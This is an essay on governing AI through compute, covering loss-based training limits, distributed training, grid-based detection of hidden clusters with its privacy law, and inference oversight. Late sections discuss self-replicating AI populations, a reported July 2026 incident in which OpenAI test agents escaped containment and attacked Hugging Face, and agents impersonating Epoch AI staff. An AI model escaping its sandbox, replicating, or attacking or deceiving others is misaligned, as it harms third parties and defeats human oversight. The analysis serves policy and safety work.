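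According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40 percent. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. These small differences in loss accompanied large changes in what the models could do.

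METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). If better algorithms caused the acceleration, the threefold rate may be badly out of date and compute thresholds may lose their value much sooner than the table suggests.

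A steep line over a few months may not reflect a lasting change in the pace of research, because a company can also produce one by catching up after a long delay. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity at once. This fits the earlier data well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

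The measurement may also be misleading. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and recent models may have trained on more code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Broader indices of AI capability show no matching break. In a 5 December note, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of next-token prediction would not capture. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

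Raschka points out that OpenAI did not publish how many FLOP each model took, which is the most important gap for compute thresholds. The chart can't show whether the improvement came from far more compute or from better methods. If it came from compute, existing thresholds would easily cover OpenAI's new models, but if it came from better methods, another developer might achieve the same improvement below the threshold.

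### Moving the threshold

To keep covering equally dangerous models, a government would have to lower its compute threshold as algorithms improved. At a threefold yearly gain, California's threshold would have to fall to the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP in 4.2 years, where it would cover many start-ups and some universities. After 8.4 years it would have to be 10²² FLOP. Three H100s can do that much computation in 90 days, and if chips kept improving at their past rate, the run would cost about $2,000 by then. Officials would have to look for hobbyists in ordinary homes and offices.

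If small-scale progress is closer to 1.9 times a year, this would still happen, but it would take about 15 years instead of eight.

A government could instead raise the threshold with the frontier, so that it covered only the few companies with the largest runs. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2023. Suppose some dangerous capability initially took as much compute as the threshold, and the threshold then rose fourfold a year while the compute needed for the capability fell threefold a year. The gap between the two would widen twelvefold each year, so after two years a developer could reproduce the capability with 1/144 of the compute that would bring the developer under oversight.

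This is still a sensible rule if the target is the frontier. Officials would see dangerous new capabilities at the companies that reach them first, and could prepare defences before those capabilities spread. But the rule gives officials no control over developers who come later, so it should not be the only protection against a capability that a small group could use to kill many people.

### Measuring capability

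Regulators could avoid the problem of efficiency gains by basing rules on tests of what models can do. A model that can help with cyberattacks would fail such a test whether its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²³ to train it. In principle, these rules would cover anyone who trains or modifies a sufficiently dangerous model, including an individual with a few chips.

Officials have to know that a model exists before they can test it. If they examined only the companies they already know from compute reports, they would still miss small developers, but requiring everyone who trains a model to submit it would bring in thousands of people whose work is harmless. Testing also has to wait until after training, and by then a developer could already have lost control of a dangerous system or had its weights stolen.

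### Limiting loss

Pachocki proposes a measure between compute and capability. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone could be a successor to current monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 50 percent.

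A loss limit has an advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for better algorithms and data. A developer that reached a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the usual compute would still have to stop there.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea and published his company's loss curve, but he doesn't think loss is enough. His main objection concerns reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026).

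Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behavior. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would track loss along with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train.

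In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. He analyzed how scores on Epoch AI's capability index depended on loss and release date for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. About 52 percent of the progress would therefore have continued with loss held constant (the plausible range is 35 to 75 percent), so a loss limit might at most halve the pace of AI progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else.

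Using both loss and a FLOP count would close more gaps than replacing one with the other. Loss captures efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, and the FLOP counts in the Californian and European rules include reinforcement learning, which is part of what loss misses. A developer could still get more from the same number of operations by improving reinforcement learning itself.

Loss is also much harder to verify than FLOP. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite, because it would give a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Subtler tricks might escape notice. Even honest comparisons need care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word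 than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so a rule that ignored this difference would make them look closer to the limit. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, but deliberate manipulation is harder to address.

Larsen and colleagues want outside auditors to detect it by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model further to reveal hidden abilities. This is much more intrusive than estimating compute by multiplying chips by hours. It would expose a company's most valuable secrets, though not necessarily anything about its customers. Few companies would be affected at first, since Pachocki addresses leading developers and asks for an industry standard, not a law. He does not say in his post who would judge whether they had followed it.

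Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm. Their biggest reservation is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped them from using. If one company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the discoveries, AI could advance very suddenly. They would therefore also like to limit research on pretraining algorithms, which would extend oversight from a company's finished models to what its researchers may work on.

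The access effect would also apply to a loss limit. A loss of 0.70 is a fixed level of performance, and each year more developers will be able to afford to reach it. An agreement among today's leading companies would not bind the newcomers. A law could bind them, but officials would then have to audit the code and data of every developer able to reach the limit, a group that would keep growing.

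## Would distributed training force regulators to inspect ordinary buildings?

Satellites can find a 30-megawatt datacenter, but not a rack of servers in a warehouse. Distributed training lets groups of chips at separate sites train one model together by exchanging updates over ordinary networks, so it could make a large run much harder to find. Developers' legal duties would stay the same, since the European and Californian thresholds count total FLOP wherever the chips are, but regulators would still need a way to catch developers who don't report. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines this problem in detail.

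### How training can leave the datacenter

In ordinary training, the chips must combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, one uncompressed set of changes to the parameters takes up about 290 gigabytes at four bytes each. Uploading it would take more than 11 hours at 57 megabits per second, the average American home upload speed that Rahman cites. For a run of 110,000 steps, the uploads alone would take 142 years.

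DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets sites communicate much less often. Each site starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites and θ_m are the parameters at site m. Subtracting Δ from the starting parameters would give the average of the copies. DiLoCo also carries over part of the direction of earlier updates, which gives a much better model. Every site then loads the result and trains for another H steps.

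The copies become less alike between exchanges, so the combined model learns a little less from the same amount of computation. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test with a language model on two machines. Exchanging updates every 128 steps cut the data sent from about 200,000 gigabytes to 94, while perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 34.1 to 35.4. Exchanging every 512 steps cut the data to 24 gigabytes, but perplexity rose to 36.4.

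Two later versions removed other obstacles. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces at staggered times while training continues, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. But faster sites still have to wait for the slowest. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) solves this with a central program that combines updates as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent them. The program gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data, and a site that drops out can rejoin later.

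Google's main reason for this work is reliability. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, a single tightly linked group spent only 40 percent of its time on useful work, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised that to 86 percent. Law-abiding companies therefore have good reason to adopt distributed training, and regulators can't treat it as suspicious in itself.

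### The largest public runs

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind when Rahman wrote in May 2026. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, which together cut the data by a factor of more than 4,000. The same reduction would shorten the 142 years of uploads to about 12 days.

The table gives the estimated sizes of four public runs, based on the standard rule of multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six.

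| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | Anyone with suitable hardware |

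Training Covenant-72B took less than half the computation at which the draft treaty would ban training, and about a two-hundredth of California's threshold. GPT-4 took more than 40 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which is no longer at the frontier, took nearly 140 times as much by Epoch AI's estimate. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that the two models were trained on different data. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a method for models above 100 billion parameters, so developers intend to train larger models this way.

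Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 datacenter chips. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a run in which 330 contributors, most of them using much cheaper consumer graphics cards, trained a model over 40 days. The model's loss stayed close to that of a comparison run in one place. The system divides the model among machines, so no contributor has to hold all of it. But at the same rate, reaching California's threshold in 40 days would take about 1.3 million contributors.

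These projects show that distributed training works, but they don't show that anyone could do it secretly. They recruited in public, and Covenant-72B used a blockchain to coordinate participants and reward them for useful work, so a regulator could have followed that run or even joined it.

Rahman concludes that distributed runs could exceed every existing compute threshold at a higher cost than ordinary training, but he extrapolates far beyond the scales anyone has tested. The experiments behind his main efficiency figures used models of at most 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies of a model. He extends the results to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh training text and can work undetected for up to two years. I find his general conclusion plausible, but the cost of the largest runs could differ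 a lot from his figures.

### Rahman's remedies

Rahman recommends four measures and rates how well each would work. The ratings are his own judgments.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
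| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A chip registry is particularly useful against distributed training, which is less efficient and so needs more chips for the same result. If the chips could also prove their location, officials could find small sites directly. The main gap is chips already in use, because an update cannot add location checks to some of them.

A distributed project is more vulnerable to whistleblowers than one large cluster, because more sites need more people to buy, install and repair the equipment. Rahman suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill that would do the same for reports of chip smuggling, and he would extend the rewards to reports of illegal training runs. Such rewards would do little to expose a foreign government's own project.

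The draft treaty originally measured clusters only by computing speed, a weakness because memory also restricts how large a model a site can hold. To address this, Rahman would require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes this requirement as part of the draft. Ordinary research workstations would stay below the limit.

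For inspections, Rahman points to the 18 short-notice visits a year that the United States and Russia could each make to the other's nuclear sites. He rejects two broader measures because capping the internet speed of AI sites would in practice mean restricting ordinary broadband customers, and monitoring internet traffic would intrude on many people without finding much.

### Looking for small sites through the grid

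All of Rahman's preferred measures begin with chips or with people who know about them. Parshall examines what officials could do without either. He studies the smallest cluster the draft treaty would regulate, which has 16 H100s. Each chip, with its share of the server, draws about a kilowatt in practice, and cooling adds roughly 60 percent, for a total of about 26 kilowatts. That is about as much electricity as 20 typical American homes use, at an average of 1.2 kilowatts each.

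That is too much for an ordinary house, and Parshall thinks officials could leave homes out of the search. That would still leave about 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings, which average more than 25 kilowatts. A training site with its own meter would stand out among them because it runs day and night, while a typical business's average load is only about half its peak, a ratio Parshall calls the load factor. In one sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only 6 of 796 had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9.

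If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, about 7,100 would look suspicious, and almost all would be innocent buildings such as cold stores. A model meant to represent the whole American building stock gives a far lower share, or about 14 buildings. These data don't settle the true number, which matters a great deal to the businesses that inspectors would visit.

Officials might be able to start with feeders, the roughly 200,000 local lines that carry power to customers, rather than with individual customers. The power entering a feeder should equal the total on its customers' meters plus some losses. British Columbia's electricity company used this balance to find cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that each of their sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, much like a 16-chip site, and reports that the company cut the thefts by over 80 percent.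 Feeder readings show only customers' combined use, so they reveal much less about any one customer. But officials would eventually need readings from a specific address to narrow the search to it.

A small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger business would not be visible in this way, so inspectors would have to visit buildings at random. The odds of finding one follow the same formula as spot checks of a training record. Suppose that 100 of 200,000 buildings contain a site. Inspectors would need about 6,000 visits, or 3,000 a year for two years, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 10 buildings contained one, they would need ten times as many visits. A larger project that is spread over more buildings is therefore easier to catch.

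Parshall finds that in many scenarios inspectors would make about as many visits as OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, which makes around 30,000 a year. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, his least favourable scenario requires about 40,000 visits, so inspectors who made only as many as OSHA might miss the run. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a training site when they visit it. The method also depends on trustworthy grid data, which makes it more useful for enforcing domestic law than for checking on a rival state.

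### Sacramento's lists of high users

Parshall leaves privacy law out of his study, but one of his examples shows the risk to privacy. For more than a decade, Sacramento's public electricity company searched its customers' records to help police find illegal cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group whose lawyers challenged the practice in court, says the company searched the records of all 650,000 customers and sent police more than 33,000 tips.

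The company greatly lowered its threshold for high use over time. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) puts it at 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 and reports that company analysts admitted air conditioning, heat pumps or simply a large house could explain such use. Parshall gives a later threshold of 3.8 kilowatts on average, or about 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, which is only about three times what a typical household uses.

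One of the plaintiffs, Alfonso Nguyen, says in EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD et al* that sheriff's deputies came to his home twice. He says that on the first visit a deputy pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house without a warrant, and that on the second, deputies accused him of growing marijuana and threatened to arrest him. According to EFF, Nguyen has never grown marijuana and uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury. EFF also says that more than 85 percent of the city's fines for growing cannabis went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list before passing it on. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they show how officials can use a neutral measurement selectively.

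Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) held that the company had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered it to stop giving police customer data for whole postal areas unless there was an "ongoing investigation". Regular requests for everyone's data, with no report of a particular crime, did not qualify. But the court rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the searches violated California's constitution, and all claims against the city and its police chief. The protection therefore comes from a statute, which legislators could change to allow a search for AI chips.

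### When reading a meter is a search

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting detailed data on homes' electricity use was itself a search under the Fourth Amendment. Naperville, Illinois, had installed meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, and residents could not refuse them. The court reasoned that the readings could show when people were at home, when they slept and which appliances they used.

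The city argued that residents had voluntarily shared the information by buying electricity, the same reasoning by which bank customers lost their protection in *United States v. Miller*. The judges doubted that it applied, since people have little real choice about having electricity in their homes. But they held that the search was reasonable because the city wanted the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and its rules barred the electricity company from giving customer data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that their conclusion might change if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to obtain.

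The most important feature in Naperville was that the city wasn't collecting meter data to catch people breaking the law, but a search for hidden AI sites would have that purpose. The ruling may also protect less as smart meters spread. Lawfare points out that the court called the collection a search at least until the meters come into general public use.

Businesses have weaker protection than homes, as Parshall notes, and inspectors can get administrative warrants to enter them. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs a warrant when an owner refuses entry, but can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that it chose the business under a neutral plan. Random inspections for AI chips could probably work the same way. A law that covered only commercial meters would therefore be on firmer legal ground than Sacramento's programme, if it also barred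 the police from using the data for anything else.

### Tracking chips or searching premises

A chip registry and a search of electricity meters could both lead an inspector to the same warehouse, but they affect different people. The registry covers only people who own AI chips, and few do. A bakery that has never bought one does not appear in it, and an error usually means that an owner has to explain a missing chip. A meter search covers every building that uses enough electricity, so the bakery has to explain that its ovens use the power.

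Given this difference, officials could look for missing chips first and request meter data only when they had a specific lead, such as a batch of registered chips that had disappeared near a particular town. That would resemble the kind of investigation the Sacramento court required. Officials would be tempted to conduct general searches mainly while many chips remained unregistered. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner suggests that this could be a long time.

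The need for such searches also depends heavily on the threshold. No public evidence suggests that amateurs could soon reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company that tried would need so much hardware that its purchases should attract attention. At the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, far more groups could afford a run, and officials would have to watch for clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary commercial building. The treaty's supporters therefore have to accept some inspections of such buildings or rely on the registry being nearly complete.

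Parshall's case for leaving homes out may not last either. Newer chips use less electricity for the same computing power, and he estimates that an efficient liquid-cooled version of the 16-chip site would draw about 15 kilowatts instead of 26. If the power needed halved three times from its present level for H100s, the site would draw 3.3 kilowatts, below the level at which Sacramento reported customers to the police.

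## Does compute oversight work when the danger comes from running models?

Registries, reporting rules and inspections are mostly meant to catch someone training a powerful model. But a developer can also improve a model's results after training, by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so anyone who obtains a finished model can skip the training that regulators watch for.

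### Capability after pretraining

Reinforcement learning after pretraining now adds a good deal to a model's abilities. A threshold based only on pretraining compute would miss this, but the Californian and European thresholds also count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

Neither law counts longer reasoning. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each extra token takes more computation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on earlier studies to suggest a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

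effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, then lets it use 10,000 times the normal computation on each task. By this rule, it would perform like a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. That is well above California's threshold, although the model's actual training only just reached the level where the draft treaty's ban begins.

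The rule has limits, because many methods stop helping after a certain amount of reasoning. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation. Longer reasoning helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. But the limits have been rising: OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

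Many copies can also divide up a job or check each other's work. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that swarms of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) will bring dramatic gains.

### Ord's two scenarios

Ord considers what would happen if developers put most of their additional computing power into inference after release. Training thresholds would miss more and more capable systems, and developers could spread the work over many datacenters instead of one large site. Other effects would make AI safer. If each task took 100 times as much computation, a company could run only 1 percent as many copies on the day it finished a model. Stolen and open-weight models would also be less useful to people without many chips, so control over chips would matter more.

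In Ord's other scenario, developers use the extra inference to train better models. His example is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search made the program much stronger than the network alone. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search. The improved network made the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeated. After 72 hours, the program beat the version that had defeated a world champion by 100 games to none. By the end of training, even the network alone played at roughly the level of a human professional.

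Ord doesn't know whether repeated rounds like this would take language models as far. If they did, a FLOP count could still include the work, since the European guidelines count the compute used to produce private synthetic data. Ord's main worry is that a company could make rapid progress internally while the public and lawmakers saw only older models. He thought companies' duties under the European law began when they released a model, but the law may also cover models used internally.

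Ord's early 2025 premise that pretraining might have stalled at about GPT-4's scale is out of date. Epoch AI has since estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 25 times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. Training thresholds therefore still cover the leading developers, though others can get around them by having models reason for longer.

Regulators could count inference compute toward the threshold, but Ord sees a serious problem with this because the same model might fall below the threshold when it answers a simple question and above it when it works on a hard one. The law would then have to regulate how people use a model as well as the model itself. He also considers a lower threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, which would be simpler but still make the rules less clear.

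### How developers divide their compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while inference takes about two. Running a model therefore uses more computation than pretraining it once the model has processed more than about three tokens for every token of training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches this point after about 30 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Ord says commercial frontier models usually pass it.

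The companies' budgets seem to contradict this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so inference made up about 31 percent of the total. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at 40 percent. Development spending is this high because most of it goes to experiments and other work. At the three companies Epoch AI studied, final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute. A threshold that applies to one model's training therefore covers a small part of what a developer does with its chips.

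Spending on inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on it in the last five months of 2025, more than twice its total for 2024.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Inference depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. A hardware limit based only on operations per second, such as the American rental limit, would therefore allow more agents each year.

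### How many agents can a cluster run?

A model with 100 billion active parameters (those it uses for each token) needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a fifth of an H100's peak speed, can therefore produce about 1,000 tokens a second:

2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ = 1,000

If each agent needs 50 tokens a second, one chip can run 20 agents. The table applies this to clusters of several sizes.

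| H100s | What the number corresponds to | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Draft treaty's limit for undeclared clusters | 320 |
| 758 | American limit on rentals to Chinese companies | 15,000 |
| 32,500 | Training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 650,000 |
| 162,500 | Training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days | 3.25 million |

Running 1,000 agents takes 50 chips, while training a model at California's threshold in 90 days takes 650 times as many. A company that has just finished such a training run could use the same chips to run 650,000 agents, a workforce as large as a big city's.

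These are rough upper estimates. Agents also need memory to read documents and keep track of long conversations. The whole model has to fit on the chips too, including parameters it doesn't use for a particular token. At one byte each, a trillion parameters would take 13 H100s to store, not counting the memory the agents need.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) made a more careful estimate of how many agents the whole world could run at once. They worked out how many processors the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run. They got 33 to 171 million agents running today's best models, or about 1.9 billion running the more efficient DeepSeek V4 Pro. Working day and night, the agents running the best models would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Delays in building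 datacenters could postpone reaching these numbers.

### Getting a model without training one

The easiest way to avoid a large training run is to download an open-weight model. The best of these trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The safety features of open-weight models offer little protection, as the $200 modification of Llama 2 Chat showed.

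A thief can also steal the weights of a closed model. A one-gigabit connection could transfer the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in about four and a half hours. Ord points out that the thief saves only the cost of training. If the model has to reason at length to perform well, using it as widely as its developer does will still take many chips. A training threshold helps against theft because it identifies the companies whose weights most need protection, and European law already requires developers above the threshold to secure them.

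In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose someone collects 10 billion tokens of answers from the 100-billion-parameter model above and uses them to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Producing the answers takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²⁰. The total is about a quarter of the amount at which the draft treaty would require approval. The developer would probably need to start from an existing open-weight model. The result would not match the larger model at everything, but it might copy a particular dangerous skill.

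The company that sells access to the stronger model can interfere with attempts to train other models on its answers, because those answers come from its machines. It can limit how many tokens each customer gets and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. American companies have already become better at this, as Z.AI found, but they can't do it well without examining how customers use their models.

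### A system that is already loose

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) described the concern about self-replicating AI systems. Copies outside human control could spend money on more copies, speed up their own computation and possibly train more advanced successors. The paper's definition didn't require the system to steal its own weights, because a person might leak them first.

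Based on the worked example, such a population of ten thousand agents would need 500 H100s. At $5.60 per chip-hour, they would cost about $25 million a year, or 28 cents an hour for each agent. The population could sustain itself if its agents earned more than that on average, legally or illegally. The real cost would be higher, since agents would sometimes be idle and memory would limit how many could share a chip, but the cost could still be low compared with human wages.

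Finding 500 chips would not require access to a leading AI company. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Five hundred chips would be about one in 44,000 of the world's H100-equivalents. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and at that rate the share represented by 500 chips would shrink by more than two-thirds annually. But demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla 2026), so chip owners have a strong commercial reason to notice if something is using their hardware without paying.

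Compute oversight could make it harder for the population of replicating agents to rent chips, especially if cloud companies had to check every customer's identity and close suspicious accounts. It would help less with stolen capacity. Officials could use a chip registry to identify which owners to warn, but each owner would still have to find and remove the intruder. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes that there is no single off switch once an agent starts replicating beyond its original infrastructure. Buterin's weekly signatures would come closest to an off switch, but copies on older chips and consumer hardware would keep running.

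Compute oversight would be a greater obstacle if the system tried to train a much stronger successor, because officials would have a good chance of noticing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could therefore limit how powerful a loose system becomes, even if they couldn't eliminate it. This assumes that the system can't improve itself just as well by modifying an open-weight model.

### The July 2026 incident

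In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

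The failure did not require a secret cluster or an illegal training run. In the worked example, 1,200 agents would need only 60 chips, far too few to stand out from ordinary work under any existing threshold. A regulator who knew the size of every training run at OpenAI could still have had no warning that these agents would cooperate in an attack.

Such failures can also happen outside large AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October, agents in a safety test run by another organisation, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

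To understand the July incident, investigators needed detailed records of what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, which chip counts and power meters don't show.

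Still, a failure at a known company is easier to deal with than copies of a model running on unknown machines. Officials know whom to call, and the company can stop its own agents. Compute reports can identify the companies that should have trained staff and a tested shutdown procedure.

### Proposals for oversight of inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Companies already sell or use the basic technology for 15 of them. For example, they count tokens for billing and limit how many requests a customer can make each minute. Ansari's readiness rating covers only whether the technology is in commercial use, so a regulator may not be able to rely on all 15. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

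The table gives Ansari's readiness ratings for some of the main options. The middle column follows from how each one works.

| Mechanism | What someone has to see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts | Amount of use by each account | In commercial use |
| Rate limits | Number of requests or tokens | In commercial use |
| Identity and request tracing | Who made each request | In commercial use |
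| Output filters | The answer, and often the question | In commercial use |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model's reasoning, which may repeat private information | In commercial use |
| Attestation from a sealed processor | Proof of which model ran | Two to three years away |
| Off-switch | Which account or model to stop | In commercial use |

Ansari also rated each mechanism against different opponents. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state that runs the model on its own hardware, because most depend on an honest provider. Account suspensions and filters separate from the model may still work after someone modifies the model's weights, but only if the model runs on a provider's machines.

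A model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Attestation would at least show whether the provider had run the approved model, but not whether the answer was harmful.

### Watching models without watching users

Records of inference can contain what millions of people asked about their health, work or politics, while a register of large training runs describes a few companies. Ansari writes that monitoring individual queries is legally closer to "communications surveillance" than to financial reporting. As of May 2026, OpenAI already kept inference logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, and Google kept some for up to 90. A law giving officials routine access to these logs would create the kind of surveillance that compute governance is supposed to avoid.

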